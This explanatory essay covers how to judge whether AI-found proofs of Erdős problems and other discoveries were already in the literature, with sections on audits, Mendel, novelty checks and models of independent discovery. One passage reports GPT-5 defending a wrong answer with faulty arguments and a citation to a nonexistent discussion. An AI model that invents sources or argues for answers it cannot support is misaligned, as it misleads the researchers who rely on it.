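# Estimating how close the existing literature was to a solution before it was found

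## What it means for a solution to be already in the literature

When someone solves a long-standing problem, part of the solution has usually been published already. Estimating how close the literature was to a solution means working out afterward how much of the answer earlier authors had published and how soon someone else would have supplied the rest. Historians ask this about famous discoveries, and patent examiners about inventions. Mathematicians have recently had to ask it about AI systems, because a system trained on much of the published record may prove a new theorem or repeat an old one, and the proof can look the same either way.

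*Prior literature* here means everything published before a stated date, whether or not the people working on the problem knew of it. This includes many publications that nobody has read for decades.

### Four distances

Solutions fall into four groups by their distance from the prior literature: a solution may already be in print, follow immediately from a published result, require combining published results or ideas, or require an idea that nobody had published. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, and their solutions include examples of all four. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects the problems at erdosproblems.com, and people have been running AI systems on them since late 2025.

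The answer to Erdős Problem 333, on sums of sets of integers, was already in print. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, then working with his friend Liam Price, posted a language model's proof and announced the problem as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Barreto and Price had made a *rediscovery*, meaning they had unknowingly reached a published result.

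Erdős and Ronald Graham posed problem 281 in 1980, and nobody had written down an answer before Neel Somani obtained one from an AI system in January 2026. The AI's argument used ergodic theory (the study of the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems). Another reader soon noticed that the answer already followed from published work, because an obscure theorem of Rogers immediately reduced the problem to a result that Davenport and Erdős had published in 1936. Erdős apparently did not know Rogers's theorem.

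Barreto and Price solved problem 728, a question about divisibility, with GPT-5.2 Pro in the same month. A search found no earlier proof, but Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, noted that the literature held similar results with similar proofs. This was a modest case of combining published ideas, which can also be very hard. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model used published tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to this problem. Quanta Magazine reported that Tim Gowers of Cambridge and the Collège de France wrote that he would have recommended such a paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Knowing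 that a solution uses only published parts therefore tells us rather little about how good it is.

Clear examples of an unpublished idea are harder to find. Price later solved a 60-year-old Erdős problem with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, and Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* described the method as apparently new for problems of its kind. The proof exposed a close connection between number theory and Markov processes, random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. In hindsight, one can find hints of that connection in earlier papers. But people judge whether those hints count as parts of the solution after they have seen the answer, and knowing the answer makes it easy to see hints in almost anything.

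When a solution is already in the literature, the problem is usually said to be contaminated. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complained that announcements of AI results often leave out important variables, including the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost and "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". He did not elaborate on what the degrees might be. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, expanded the phrase into a spectrum. At one end, an earlier author has published the solution, which is "hence in the model's training data", and the model repeats it. Towards the other end, the solution applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution lies, since even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing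 methods that everyone had missed.

The "hence" in that description is usually correct, but problem 281 is an exception. Rogers's theorem does not seem to be available online, and AI tools appear to have had no record of it. Because a result can be in the prior literature without being in the training data, it is better to use separate terms for the two. *Contamination* is the presence of a solution, or part of one, in the material that developers used to train an AI system.

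### Content gap and expected wait

"How close was the literature?" can mean two things, which people often confuse. The *content gap* is the ideas and steps that a skilled reader of the prior literature would still have had to supply to reach the solution. The *expected wait* is the average number of years until someone else would have found the solution if the actual discoverer had not.

A toy calculation separates them. Suppose that people make *n* serious attempts on a problem each year, and that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Solutions then arrive at an average rate of *np* a year, and

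expected wait = 1 / (*np*) years.

A larger content gap lowers *p*, the chance that any one attempt succeeds, because the solver has to supply more. The number of attempts per year, *n*, depends on other things, such as fashion, prize money and whether anyone remembers the problem. If half of all competent attempts would solve a forgotten puzzle, but someone tries it only once in fifty years, then *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 0.02, so the expected wait is 100 years. If a celebrated problem gets a thousand attempts a year, each with a one in a thousand chance of success, the expected wait is one year. Anyone who judged difficulty by the wait would wrongly rank the forgotten puzzle as harder.

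Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The answer to Problem 281 was one step away from published results for 45 years.

The website also shows that *n* changes over time. Quanta Magazine counted 111 problems that moved from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's list between January 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because someone had found or verified an old proof. Then a team led by Google DeepMind ran a model on 700 of the open entries, and hobbyists did the same in batches. The number of attempts jumped for every problem on the list, and a wait of decades could shrink to months even though the content gap had not changed. An estimate of the wait therefore depends on whether the problem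 was neglected or many people were trying language models on it, and this assumption has to be stated.

### Three choices behind any estimate

Anyone who estimates either quantity has to settle three things first, and different settings can give opposite answers for the same discovery.

A study needs a *cutoff date*, after which no text counts as existing literature. Soon after OpenAI announced the unit distance result, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of sets of real numbers. The content gap for their result includes the idea of using such techniques if the cutoff is the start of May 2026, but not if it is the end of that month, when the argument they modelled theirs on was already in print. Sometimes a single study needs more than one date. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures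 that had no known proof as of August 2026, so that a model whose training ended earlier could not have learned one. The offline library they gave the models, about 476,000 mathematics papers, stops in 2022.

Another question is whether to measure the gap against the knowledge of one expert, of a field, or of everything in print. For problem 281 in 1980, the only step missing from the printed literature was noticing that two theorems fit together. The gap was larger relative to Erdős's own knowledge, because he would have had to prove Rogers's theorem afresh or find some other route. The content gap, as defined above, assumes a reader with the whole literature to hand. The expected wait depends on what actual people have read, which is one more reason the two measures differ.

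The last is how much effort to allow. Without a limit there would be no gap, at least in mathematics, because every theorem follows from the axioms and a reader with unlimited time would need nothing else. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 and 72 hours of working time for each problem. Their limit affected the result, since the only model that solved anything resolved two of the conjectures within it and five once they allowed repeated attempts and larger budgets.

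### Mendel's paper, 1866 to 1900

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, crossed varieties of garden pea from 1856 to 1863. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, the hybrids all had round seeds. When the hybrids fertilised themselves, about three in four of their offspring had round seeds and the rest had wrinkled ones. He explained the ratio by the make-up of the egg and pollen cells. *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* (Vyskot and Siroky, 2022) recounts that he gave two lectures on the work in February and March 1865, published it in the proceedings of the local natural science society in 1866 and sent copies to botanists across Europe. The work drew little response, and in 1900 the botanists Carl Correns, Erich Tschermak and Hugo de Vries each announced much the same result.

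It is hard to maintain the popular story that Mendel's paper was lost in an obscure journal. The journal had over 300 subscribers besides its exchanges with other institutions, as Gliboff (2015) points out in *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics*, and major European research libraries held it. De Castro (2016), in *Johann Gregor Mendel*, counts fourteen libraries in the United States that have original copies today. According to Moore (2001), in *The "Rediscovery" of Mendel's Work*, nineteenth-century authors cited the paper as a sound piece of work on hybrids, with no sign that they found it out of the ordinary.

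Mendel's paper lacked readers who could use it. *Mendel and Darwin*, a study of the links between the two men, reports that Charles Darwin owned a book by Wilhelm Focke that summarised Mendel's experiments, but that the pages with the summaries are still uncut. Carl Nägeli of Munich did read Mendel, and wrote to him. In *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics*, Van Dijk and Ellis (2016) describe Nägeli as the leading authority on natural hybrids and the person best placed to see what the pea results meant. He responded to them with what Mendel called "mistrustful caution". Mendel went on to work on hawkweeds, at Nägeli's urging according to Moore, but could not repeat his pea results with them. Neither man knew that hawkweeds set seed without fertilisation.

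Nägeli's caution was less foolish than it looks now. The breeding literature of the period was full of results that contradicted Mendel's, and Gliboff argues that this is why nobody took the paper for a breakthrough. Johann von Fischer reported that the young in his rodent crosses always took after the father in coat colour. Georg von Guaita crossed ordinary mice with a "waltzing" variety and got 36 normal to 8 waltzing in the second generation, or 4.5 to 1. Mendel's own string beans produced a whole range of flower colours where his rule predicted two. In a letter reprinted in *Johann Gregor Mendel: Born to be a scientist?*, he acknowledged that his results "were not easily compatible with our contemporary scientific knowledge" and that, as far as he knew, no one had tried to repeat the experiments. The right answer was published 34 years before it became available in any practical sense,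 since even a botanist of 1880 who had every relevant paper would have found it among a number of wrong ones, with no good way to tell which it was.

How close the literature of 1899 was to Mendelian genetics also depends on what counts as the solution. If it is the three-to-one ratio in peas and its explanation, it had been in print since 1866. If it is a general law of heredity, something was still missing. Moore stresses that Mendel wrote about the formation of hybrids, never used the word "heredity" and did not state the laws that now carry his name. Correns made the same point in 1922. On that reading, a botanist of 1899 who knew Mendel's paper well would still have had to generalise from it.

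It is also unclear whether the three botanists reached Mendel's explanation independently. Correns said that it came to him "like a flash" as he lay awake one morning in the autumn of 1899, and that he read Mendel a few weeks later. In 1974 the historian Robert Olby wrote that there were good grounds for thinking Correns, alone of the three, had made the connection without Mendel's help, but by 1985 he called the matter uncertain. Then Rheinberger (1995), in *When Did Carl Correns Read Gregor Mendel's Paper?*, published a page from Correns's research notes, dated 16 April 1896, that summarises Mendel's paper and includes the three-to-one ratio. Rheinberger thinks Correns probably missed the point in 1896 and may have forgotten the note, and does not accuse him of lying. He leaves open whether the paper was at the back of Correns's mind all along.

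The evidence against de Vries is a change in how he reported his results. He had counted 99 hairy and 54 hairless plants in one second generation, about 1.8 to 1, and before 1900 he described this as two thirds to one third. In 1900, Moore notes, he reported the same cross as three quarters to one quarter. He also replaced his own terms "active" and "latent" with Mendel's "dominant" and "recessive", in a paper that did not mention Mendel. Tschermak's claim to rediscovery is weaker still, because his papers show little grasp of why the ratio should occur. Not everyone accepts the revision. Vyskot and Siroky still describe the three as formulating the laws independently, though they also note that Correns had come across Mendel's paper in 1896. Zevenhuizen (2021), in *Recognizing Mendel*, says only that decades of study have had "various outcomes".

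The dispute greatly affects any estimate of the expected wait. Three independent discoveries within a few months would suggest that the result was due by 1900, with or without Mendel. If only Correns found it independently, the wait without Mendel would have lasted from 1865 to 1899. If all three relied on Mendel's 1866 paper, nobody had yet found the result without his help, and the wait would have been longer than 35 years, though the record doesn't show how much longer. The choice of cutoff date is also delicate, because Correns received de Vries's paper on 21 April 1900 and mailed his own the next day.

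## Checking whether the answer had already been published

The most direct way to measure how much of a solution was already in print is to search the literature. In October 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search for published answers to every problem marked "open" on Bloom's website, and found them for ten. Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, wrote that the ten had been "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

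Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, he explained, "open" means only that he personally knows of no paper with a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the announcement embarrassing. The post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

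A published solution can stay hidden even from people who are looking for it. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, describe several Erdős problems for which this happened. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page collection of problems that some 700 later papers cite, and any of those papers might have contained the answer. The solution to problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that uses different vocabulary, proves something more general and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Christian Pommerenke settled problem 1043 in 1961 in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind that comment was in an earlier paper in German. Even the published review of the 1961 paper omitted the solution.

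GPT-5 sometimes had to add a step to a published result. For problem 750, it found a 1982 theorem about a slightly different question and added a one-line argument that turned the theorem into partial progress on Erdős's problem. An ordinary search engine could not have made that connection because no page contained it.

### An audit of 700 problems

The largest published audit of AI solutions began two months later. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on all 700 problems that the website still listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). A component of Aletheia checks its arguments in ordinary language, and 212 answers passed. Mathematicians then read these answers and gave a definite verdict on 200. They could not reach one on the other 12, for instance because the question was open-ended.

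Of those 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. For nine of those 13, the literature already contained a solution. That left four that seemed to be new, or about one for every 175 problems attempted.

This low rate seems to have been typical at the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts on the Erdős problems in which one to two per cent succeeded, mostly on the easier ones. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but auditing a correct answer has not changed much. Feng and colleagues were surprised that their longest and hardest task was checking whether the correct answers were already in print and whether they addressed the right question. Their work provides a fairly complete procedure for these checks.

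### Fixing the question

An auditor first has to decide what the problem is, because a search for solutions to the wrong problem can't show whether the intended one had already been solved. The 50 answers that were correct but did not address the intended problem mostly resulted from ambiguous terms. Aletheia had not been given the list of conventions on Bloom's site, so it often interpreted a term in a legitimate way that Erdős had not intended, which made many of the problems trivial.

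Sometimes the error was already in the original source. Aletheia correctly answered problem 75, which asks about infinite graphs, as the website worded it, and the website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But outside experts pointed out to the team that Erdős had misstated his question in that paper, though he stated it correctly in two others.

A problem's wording can also change how much an answer is worth. Problem 654 is whether, among *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia found an elementary counterexample with all the points on two crossing lines. In other papers, however, Erdős had added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this example. Aletheia's attempt at that version was wrong, so the team counted the problem as only partly solved.

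### Searching and asking

Once the question is settled, the auditor searches for a published answer, today usually by asking a language model. After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began posting their failed searches on the website so that readers could see which problems GPT-5 and similar models had found no solution for. Sawhney and Sellke call such a record a "soft certificate" that the literature probably has no answer. Making one takes little effort, and anyone can add to it, but the models will miss a solution that is not online or that nobody has described in terms similar to the problem's.

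Specialists find some earlier solutions that searches miss. Problem 1089 is to find how many points in *d*-dimensional space guarantee at least *n* different distances between them, and how that number grows with *d*. Aletheia worked out the growth rate correctly. The team's experts eventually found the same answer in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai. The two seem not to have known that they were answering a question from Erdős, and a search for the problem by name could not have led to their remark.

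A solution can be published before the problem is posed. Erdős and Graham posed problem 333 three years after Erdős and Donald Newman had published a theorem that settles it almost immediately. Aletheia had found that paper some weeks before Barreto and Price announced their solution on Christmas morning, so Feng and colleagues could correct the announcement quickly. Barreto then asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature, and said in a comment that Quanta Magazine quotes that he had now "fallen for this twice". Problem 707 is a more extreme case, because Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős made the conjecture.

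Specialists can also judge how far a new proof is from what they already know. Aletheia's solution to problem 652 counts as new because no earlier author seems to have written it down, but it follows immediately from a published theorem of Pach and Sharir. Feng and colleagues judge that none of their four new solutions would make a research paper on its own and that some are at the level of student exercises. They make a partial exception for the solution to problem 1051, which asks whether the sum of a certain kind of infinite series must be irrational. They could not trace its argument to any particular predecessor, and a later paper generalised it.

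### Reading the model's reasoning

When an auditor finds an earlier solution, the next step is to check whether the AI system used it. Feng and colleagues sorted their nine cases this way. In five, Aletheia had found the published result and mostly just cited it. In the other four (problems 397, 659, 935 and 1089), it produced its own argument, and people found the earlier solution afterwards. The team read the logs of the model's reasoning for these four and saw no sign that it had opened the earlier source.

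Problem 397 is the easiest of them to follow. Write C(*m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*, so that C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. Erdős and Graham asked whether only finitely many products of such numbers are equal to each other when all the *m*'s involved are different. Aletheia answered no, by giving a recipe that produces a new pair of equal products for every whole number from 3 upwards. The first pair is

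C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49).

Anyone can check the equation, because C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), which makes both sides equal to 5,544 times C(49). Another pair of AI systems later found the same recipe. Then somebody noticed that the question was essentially the same as one in the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team, which a commenter on an online forum had called "too easy". So the prior literature on a research problem can include school competitions.

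A log records only what a system looked up while it was working, not what it absorbed in training. On problem 1089, Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper, but it referred many times to that paper's sequel, which has almost the same authors and title. Feng and colleagues think this was very likely "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that the model repeated something it had learned from the 1981 paper without being able to identify the source.

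*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* contains a clearer example. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had been curious about for years. The model first defended a wrong answer with several faulty arguments, one of which cited a nonexistent discussion on a question-and-answer website. When challenged, it produced an elegant proof that the quantity they were interested in is at least *n*/2, rounded down. The two researchers then found a construction showing that this bound is exact. Soon afterwards they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound as GPT-5's.

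Guruswami and Gopalan next started a fresh conversation and asked GPT-5 Pro whether it had any information about the question, and it named Alon's paper. This step would be sensible in any audit, because a system that does not mention its source while proving a theorem may still find it when asked directly. However, matching proofs are not conclusive evidence of copying. If a question has one natural short proof, two people working separately will both find it, and a person and a machine might too.

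Dates can sometimes settle whether a model copied its answer. Aletheia's answer to problem 935 uses the same construction as a comment that Wouter van Doorn, a regular on the website, posted there on 20 November 2025 about a different problem. The comment was written after the model's training cutoff, so the model could not have learned it in training, and the logs showed that Aletheia had not visited the page during the run. The evidence that this was a rediscovery is about as strong as one could hope for. The argument was also easy, as Feng and colleagues remark that experts would know it well and that it could be set as an exercise for a graduate student.

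### Revising the count

Feng and colleagues once had nine solutions they believed were new. By the time they released the paper, their own searches and the outside experts they consulted had reduced the number to five. Van Doorn then pointed out his comment, and the version of 5 February 2026 moved problem 935 to the rediscoveries, leaving four. All five removals were due to existing literature rather than mathematical errors.

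This is why they describe their classification as "an upper bound on novelty". More searching may show that a solution counted as new had already been published, but it is unlikely to show the reverse unless someone finds that an earlier paper did not prove what people thought it did. They also say it is plausible that people had already found every AI solution in this group, including those not yet located in print. In their view, the results are so simple that a mathematician who found one might not have bothered to publish it, or might have published only a general theorem that contains it. That is a guess, and a literature search could not confirm that someone had found a result without publishing it. If they are right, the count of four overstates what was new to mathematicians as well as what was new in print.

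Problem 281, which an AI system solved in January 2026, shows how much even a careful audit can miss. The problem starts with an infinite list of numbers *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, ... and, for each number, a set of integers spaced that far apart, such as every third integer starting from 1. Suppose the sets together cover almost all the integers, wherever each set starts. Erdős and Graham asked whether some finite number of the sets must then cover, say, 99 per cent of the integers, with the same number being enough for every choice of starting points.

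The problem is difficult because the sets' starting points can be chosen in endlessly many ways. Rogers proved that the sets cover the smallest share of the integers when they all pass through zero. For example, two sets with spacings of 2 and 4 cover only the even numbers, or half of all integers, if both pass through zero, but three quarters if the second starts from 1 instead. It is therefore enough to solve the worst case, where every set passes through zero, and Davenport and Erdős had done that in 1936.

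The Decoder reported that Tao had at first called the AI solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI system solving an open problem. Understandably, he had missed the theorem. It appears in a 1966 book by Halberstam and Roth, who credit it to a private communication from Rogers, and only a few later papers mention it. Five experts who wrote a well-known 2007 paper in the same area did not know of it until a colleague told them. It has since become better known. Kucheriaviy (2026) extends it to other number systems in *An Analogue of Rogers’ Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings* and credits a blog post by Tao with drawing attention to it.

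Mathematicians still classify problem 281 in different ways. Tao moved it to the part of his public list for problems with earlier solutions. Feng and colleagues kept it among the new results by AI systems, noting that the AI's proof differs from the one in the literature. Both choices are defensible, because the answer was available in 1966 but the AI's proof was not. An audit should therefore record separately whether the answer was new and whether the proof was new.

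### Problems that nobody has published

One way to avoid this searching is to use questions whose solutions have never been public. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten such questions, called First Proof. The questions had come up in their own research, and they had solved all ten without publishing the proofs. They posted encrypted answers and released the key about a week later, so that AI developers had a short time to try the questions.

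Keeping the solutions secret guards against the main kind of contamination, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that has never left its author's files. The protection is imperfect, however, and a sketch of the solution to one of the ten questions turned out to be available online. Someone else may also have published an equivalent theorem, perhaps in another field's vocabulary, as happened with problem 515. Anyone setting such a test therefore still has to search the literature for their own questions, though knowing the answer makes it much easier to recognise when it is stated differently.

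### Materials and microbes

Audits are more contentious in the experimental sciences, where it can be hard to tell whether two results are the same. In 2023 a group led by Gerbrand Ceder in Berkeley, California, reported in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. The following year a group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave examined each product and concluded that none was new.

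Much of the dispute concerned disorder. The computer predictions that A-Lab worked from gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share the same positions at random. Critics argued that many of the powders were disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Searching a database of known materials for the predicted, ordered structure would find no match, even when the powder was a known compound. The critics also thought the automated analysis of the X-ray data was too unreliable to distinguish ordered from disordered structures. Ceder conceded that a person could have analysed the data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That defence may well be fair, but it does not answer the objection that many of the compounds were already known.

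A similar argument arose over MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes crystal structures with requested properties. Its developers tested it by having one of its proposals, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr2O6, made in a laboratory. In 2025 the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the product was a disordered compound that had been in the literature since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. Microsoft had noted that the tantalum and chromium atoms in the sample were disordered, but maintained that the structure otherwise matched the model's proposal. The two sides disagree, in effect, about whether the ordered structure the model proposed and the disordered one made in the laboratory are the same discovery.

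In the best-known case in biology, Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates and ranks research hypotheses, took about two days to suggest how certain small pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis was that they pick up tails from a range of viruses, which let them enter new hosts. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already reached the same conclusion after years of experiments but had not yet published it.

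But in 2023 the same group had published a paper whose title already said that these pieces of DNA steal the tails of viruses, and *New Scientist* reported that the system had been given that paper. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails could come from viruses of other species. Penadés replied that the parts of the answer had all been published separately and that the system had put them together. By his account, then, the system combined published ideas, and the content gap was small. The experiments were still needed to find out whether the suggestion was true.

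### Automated novelty checks

Because auditing takes so much expert time, developers of automated research systems have tried to have software do it. Most of these systems include a novelty check, which compares each new research idea with earlier papers and rejects those that don't seem new. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing checks and their own, ClaimNov, in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*

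The researchers had a language model rewrite each of 95 recent machine-learning papers as a research proposal in four ways, from a light change of voice to a complete restructuring. A good check should reject these 380 proposals when the original paper is among the earlier papers it searches, and accept them when the original has been removed. It should also accept 400 computer-generated ideas the researchers assembled, which had no match in the earlier papers but which other scientists later published, at least in part.

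| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Still rejected with the original removed | Later-published ideas wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
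| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Several of these checks are almost useless as evidence. The first in the table caught every disguised paper, but only because it rejects almost everything. ScholarEval, at its default setting, rejected nothing. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov did much better, but the difference between them is too small to be sure it is real.

ClaimNov splits a proposal into its claims, usually two or three. For each claim, it retrieves the most similar claims from earlier papers and has a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A stronger model then uses all the ratings to decide whether to reject the proposal. The splitting seems to matter, because when Liu and colleagues gave the stronger model only the most similar abstracts, it wrongly rejected 11.8 per cent of the later-published ideas. Most good research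 repeats something, so rejecting a proposal whenever one central claim is old also works badly, and that rule wrongly rejected 56.8 per cent of the later-published ideas.

The high scores were achieved on an easier task than a human auditor faces. The checks didn't include a literature search, because the researchers supplied a fixed pool of at most 20 papers for the disguised proposals and at most 400 for the others. The disguised proposals were also complete but reworded copies, whereas the earlier source of a solution to an Erdős problem tends to be a remark or a special case.

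A second test came closer to that situation. The researchers collected 160 conference submissions for which a reviewer had named an earlier paper that established one of the claims. ClaimNov ranked that paper first among about 20 in only 21 per cent of cases. Picking the paper whose text was most similar to the whole proposal succeeded in 37 per cent. The best current checks can therefore recognise a disguised copy when given the original, but they usually cannot identify which earlier paper a partly new idea repeats. An auditor could reasonably use one to sort a long list of candidates, but a pass would not prove that an idea is new.

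### Estimating what every search missed

Even the best search will miss some earlier solutions. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many published solutions two searches both missed.

Suppose two teams separately search the literature for solutions to the same list of open problems. The first team finds published solutions to 20 problems and the second to 15, with 12 problems in common. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20, so it seems to catch about 60 per cent of what there is to find. If its 15 finds are 60 per cent of the total, the total is 25. Between them the teams have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, so about two solutions remain undiscovered. In general, if the searches find *a* and *b* solutions with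 *m* in common, then

estimated total = *ab* / *m*, and
estimated number missed by both = (*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*) / *m*.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the overlap had been 10 instead of 12, the estimated total would have been 30, with five solutions still missing.

The more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes the two searches are independent, meaning that a solution the first team found is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second team's search. Literature searches almost never satisfy this, because both teams can easily find a paper with a clear title in a well-indexed journal and will struggle to find a footnote in a 1966 book. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate is too low and is best read as a minimum. If the literature in the example also held ten solutions as obscure as Rogers's theorem, which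 neither team was likely to find, the formula would still give a total of 25 when the true number was 35.

It helps if the two searches use different methods, for example if one team uses a language model and the other writes to specialists. Both must also start from the same list. The two big searches of the Erdős problems started from different lists, because the website had already marked GPT-5's October finds as solved by the time Aletheia ran in December. Their finds could not overlap, so the formula cannot be used.

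The December results help show how much the October search missed. Problems 333, 591, 705 and 992 all had solutions in print by 2010 and, judging by their numbers, were all on the website when GPT-5 searched the open problems. It seems to have missed them. GPT-5 therefore found at most 10 of the 14 complete solutions available, or about 71 per cent, and the true figure is lower if Aletheia also missed some.

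## Independent discovery as evidence that a solution was near

A literature search can show how much of a solution was in print, but not how soon someone would have found the rest. The traditional evidence for the timing is a *multiple*, a discovery that two or more people or teams made independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection, so the world would probably have had the theory by about 1860 even if one of them had died young. It is much harder to say what would have happened without the person or team behind a *singleton*, a discovery made only once.

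In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by two or more people. The list included the calculus, developed by Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, and the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both took to the patent office on the same day. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions depend mainly on what a culture already has and little on who the inventor is, because someone will put the parts together once they exist.

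However, the list doesn't include the total number of discoveries from which the multiples were drawn. A total of 148 multiples would be 74% of 200 discoveries, but less than 0.1% of 200,000. As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, such lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often they do.

The sociologist Robert Merton, working with Elinor Barber, reported a longer list of 264 multiples in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He went further and argued that every discovery is in principle a multiple, and that many apparent singletons are multiples cut short by the first publication, because everyone else working on the problem gave up when they saw it. He had some evidence, including scientists' accounts of dropping work after someone beat them to it. But if a singleton can always count as an interrupted multiple,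 no list of discoveries could prove him wrong. Testing the idea requires knowing how many singletons to expect.

### The Poisson model

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, modelled independent discovery in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by picturing a thousand blindfolded men reaching at random for a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples end up in one hand, some in several and some in none. The psychologist Dean Simonton developed and tested the idea in a series of papers from 1978 onwards.

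Suppose that many people each have a small, independent chance of finding a result, and that on average *m* of them find it. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare, independent events occur. The probability that exactly *k* people find the result is

P(*k*) = *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ / *k*!

where e is about 2.718. Nobody finds the result with probability e⁻ᵐ, and exactly one person finds it with probability *m*e⁻ᵐ. Results that nobody finds never appear in any count of discoveries, so they have to be left out. Among the rest,

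share of discoveries that are multiples = 1 − *m* / (eᵐ − 1).

A person who has made a discovery may want to know the chance that somebody else made it too. Since the others' chances do not depend on hers, this is simply the probability that they produce at least one discovery between them:

probability that a given discoverer has a rival = 1 − e⁻ᵐ.

Price's orchard has a thousand men and a thousand apples, so *m* is 1. On average, 368 apples stay on the tree, one man takes each of another 368, and two or more men grab each of the remaining 264. Multiples therefore make up 264 of the 632 apples picked, or 42 per cent. Of the thousand men, 632, or 63 per cent, grab the same apple as someone else. The percentage is higher for men because each multiple involves at least two of them.

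Merton had also found 264 multiples, and Price noticed that their sizes were close to the model's:

| Number of discoverers | Merton's multiples | Model with *m* = 1 and 1,000 findable results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Merton's list has no singletons, so the comparison covers only part of the distribution, and because Price was free to choose the number of apples. The ratios between successive counts do not depend on that choice. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets to doublets is *m*/3, the ratio of quadruplets to triplets is *m*/4, and so on. Each ratio should give the same value of *m*, but Merton's counts give 0.85, 1.3 and 1.8. The counts are small, but an upward drift would be expected if a few problems attracted far more people than the rest,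 or if historians looked harder for forgotten rivals of famous discoverers.

*m* can also be calculated from the measured share of multiples. The best modern figure for that share, from research on protein structures, is 2.9 per cent. When *m* is small, the share is roughly *m*/2, so *m* is about 0.06 and a given discoverer has about a 6 per cent chance of having a rival, compared with 63 per cent under Price's value of *m*. Price's value implies that most discoverers are replaceable within a short time, while the protein value implies that very few are.

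### Where the assumptions fail

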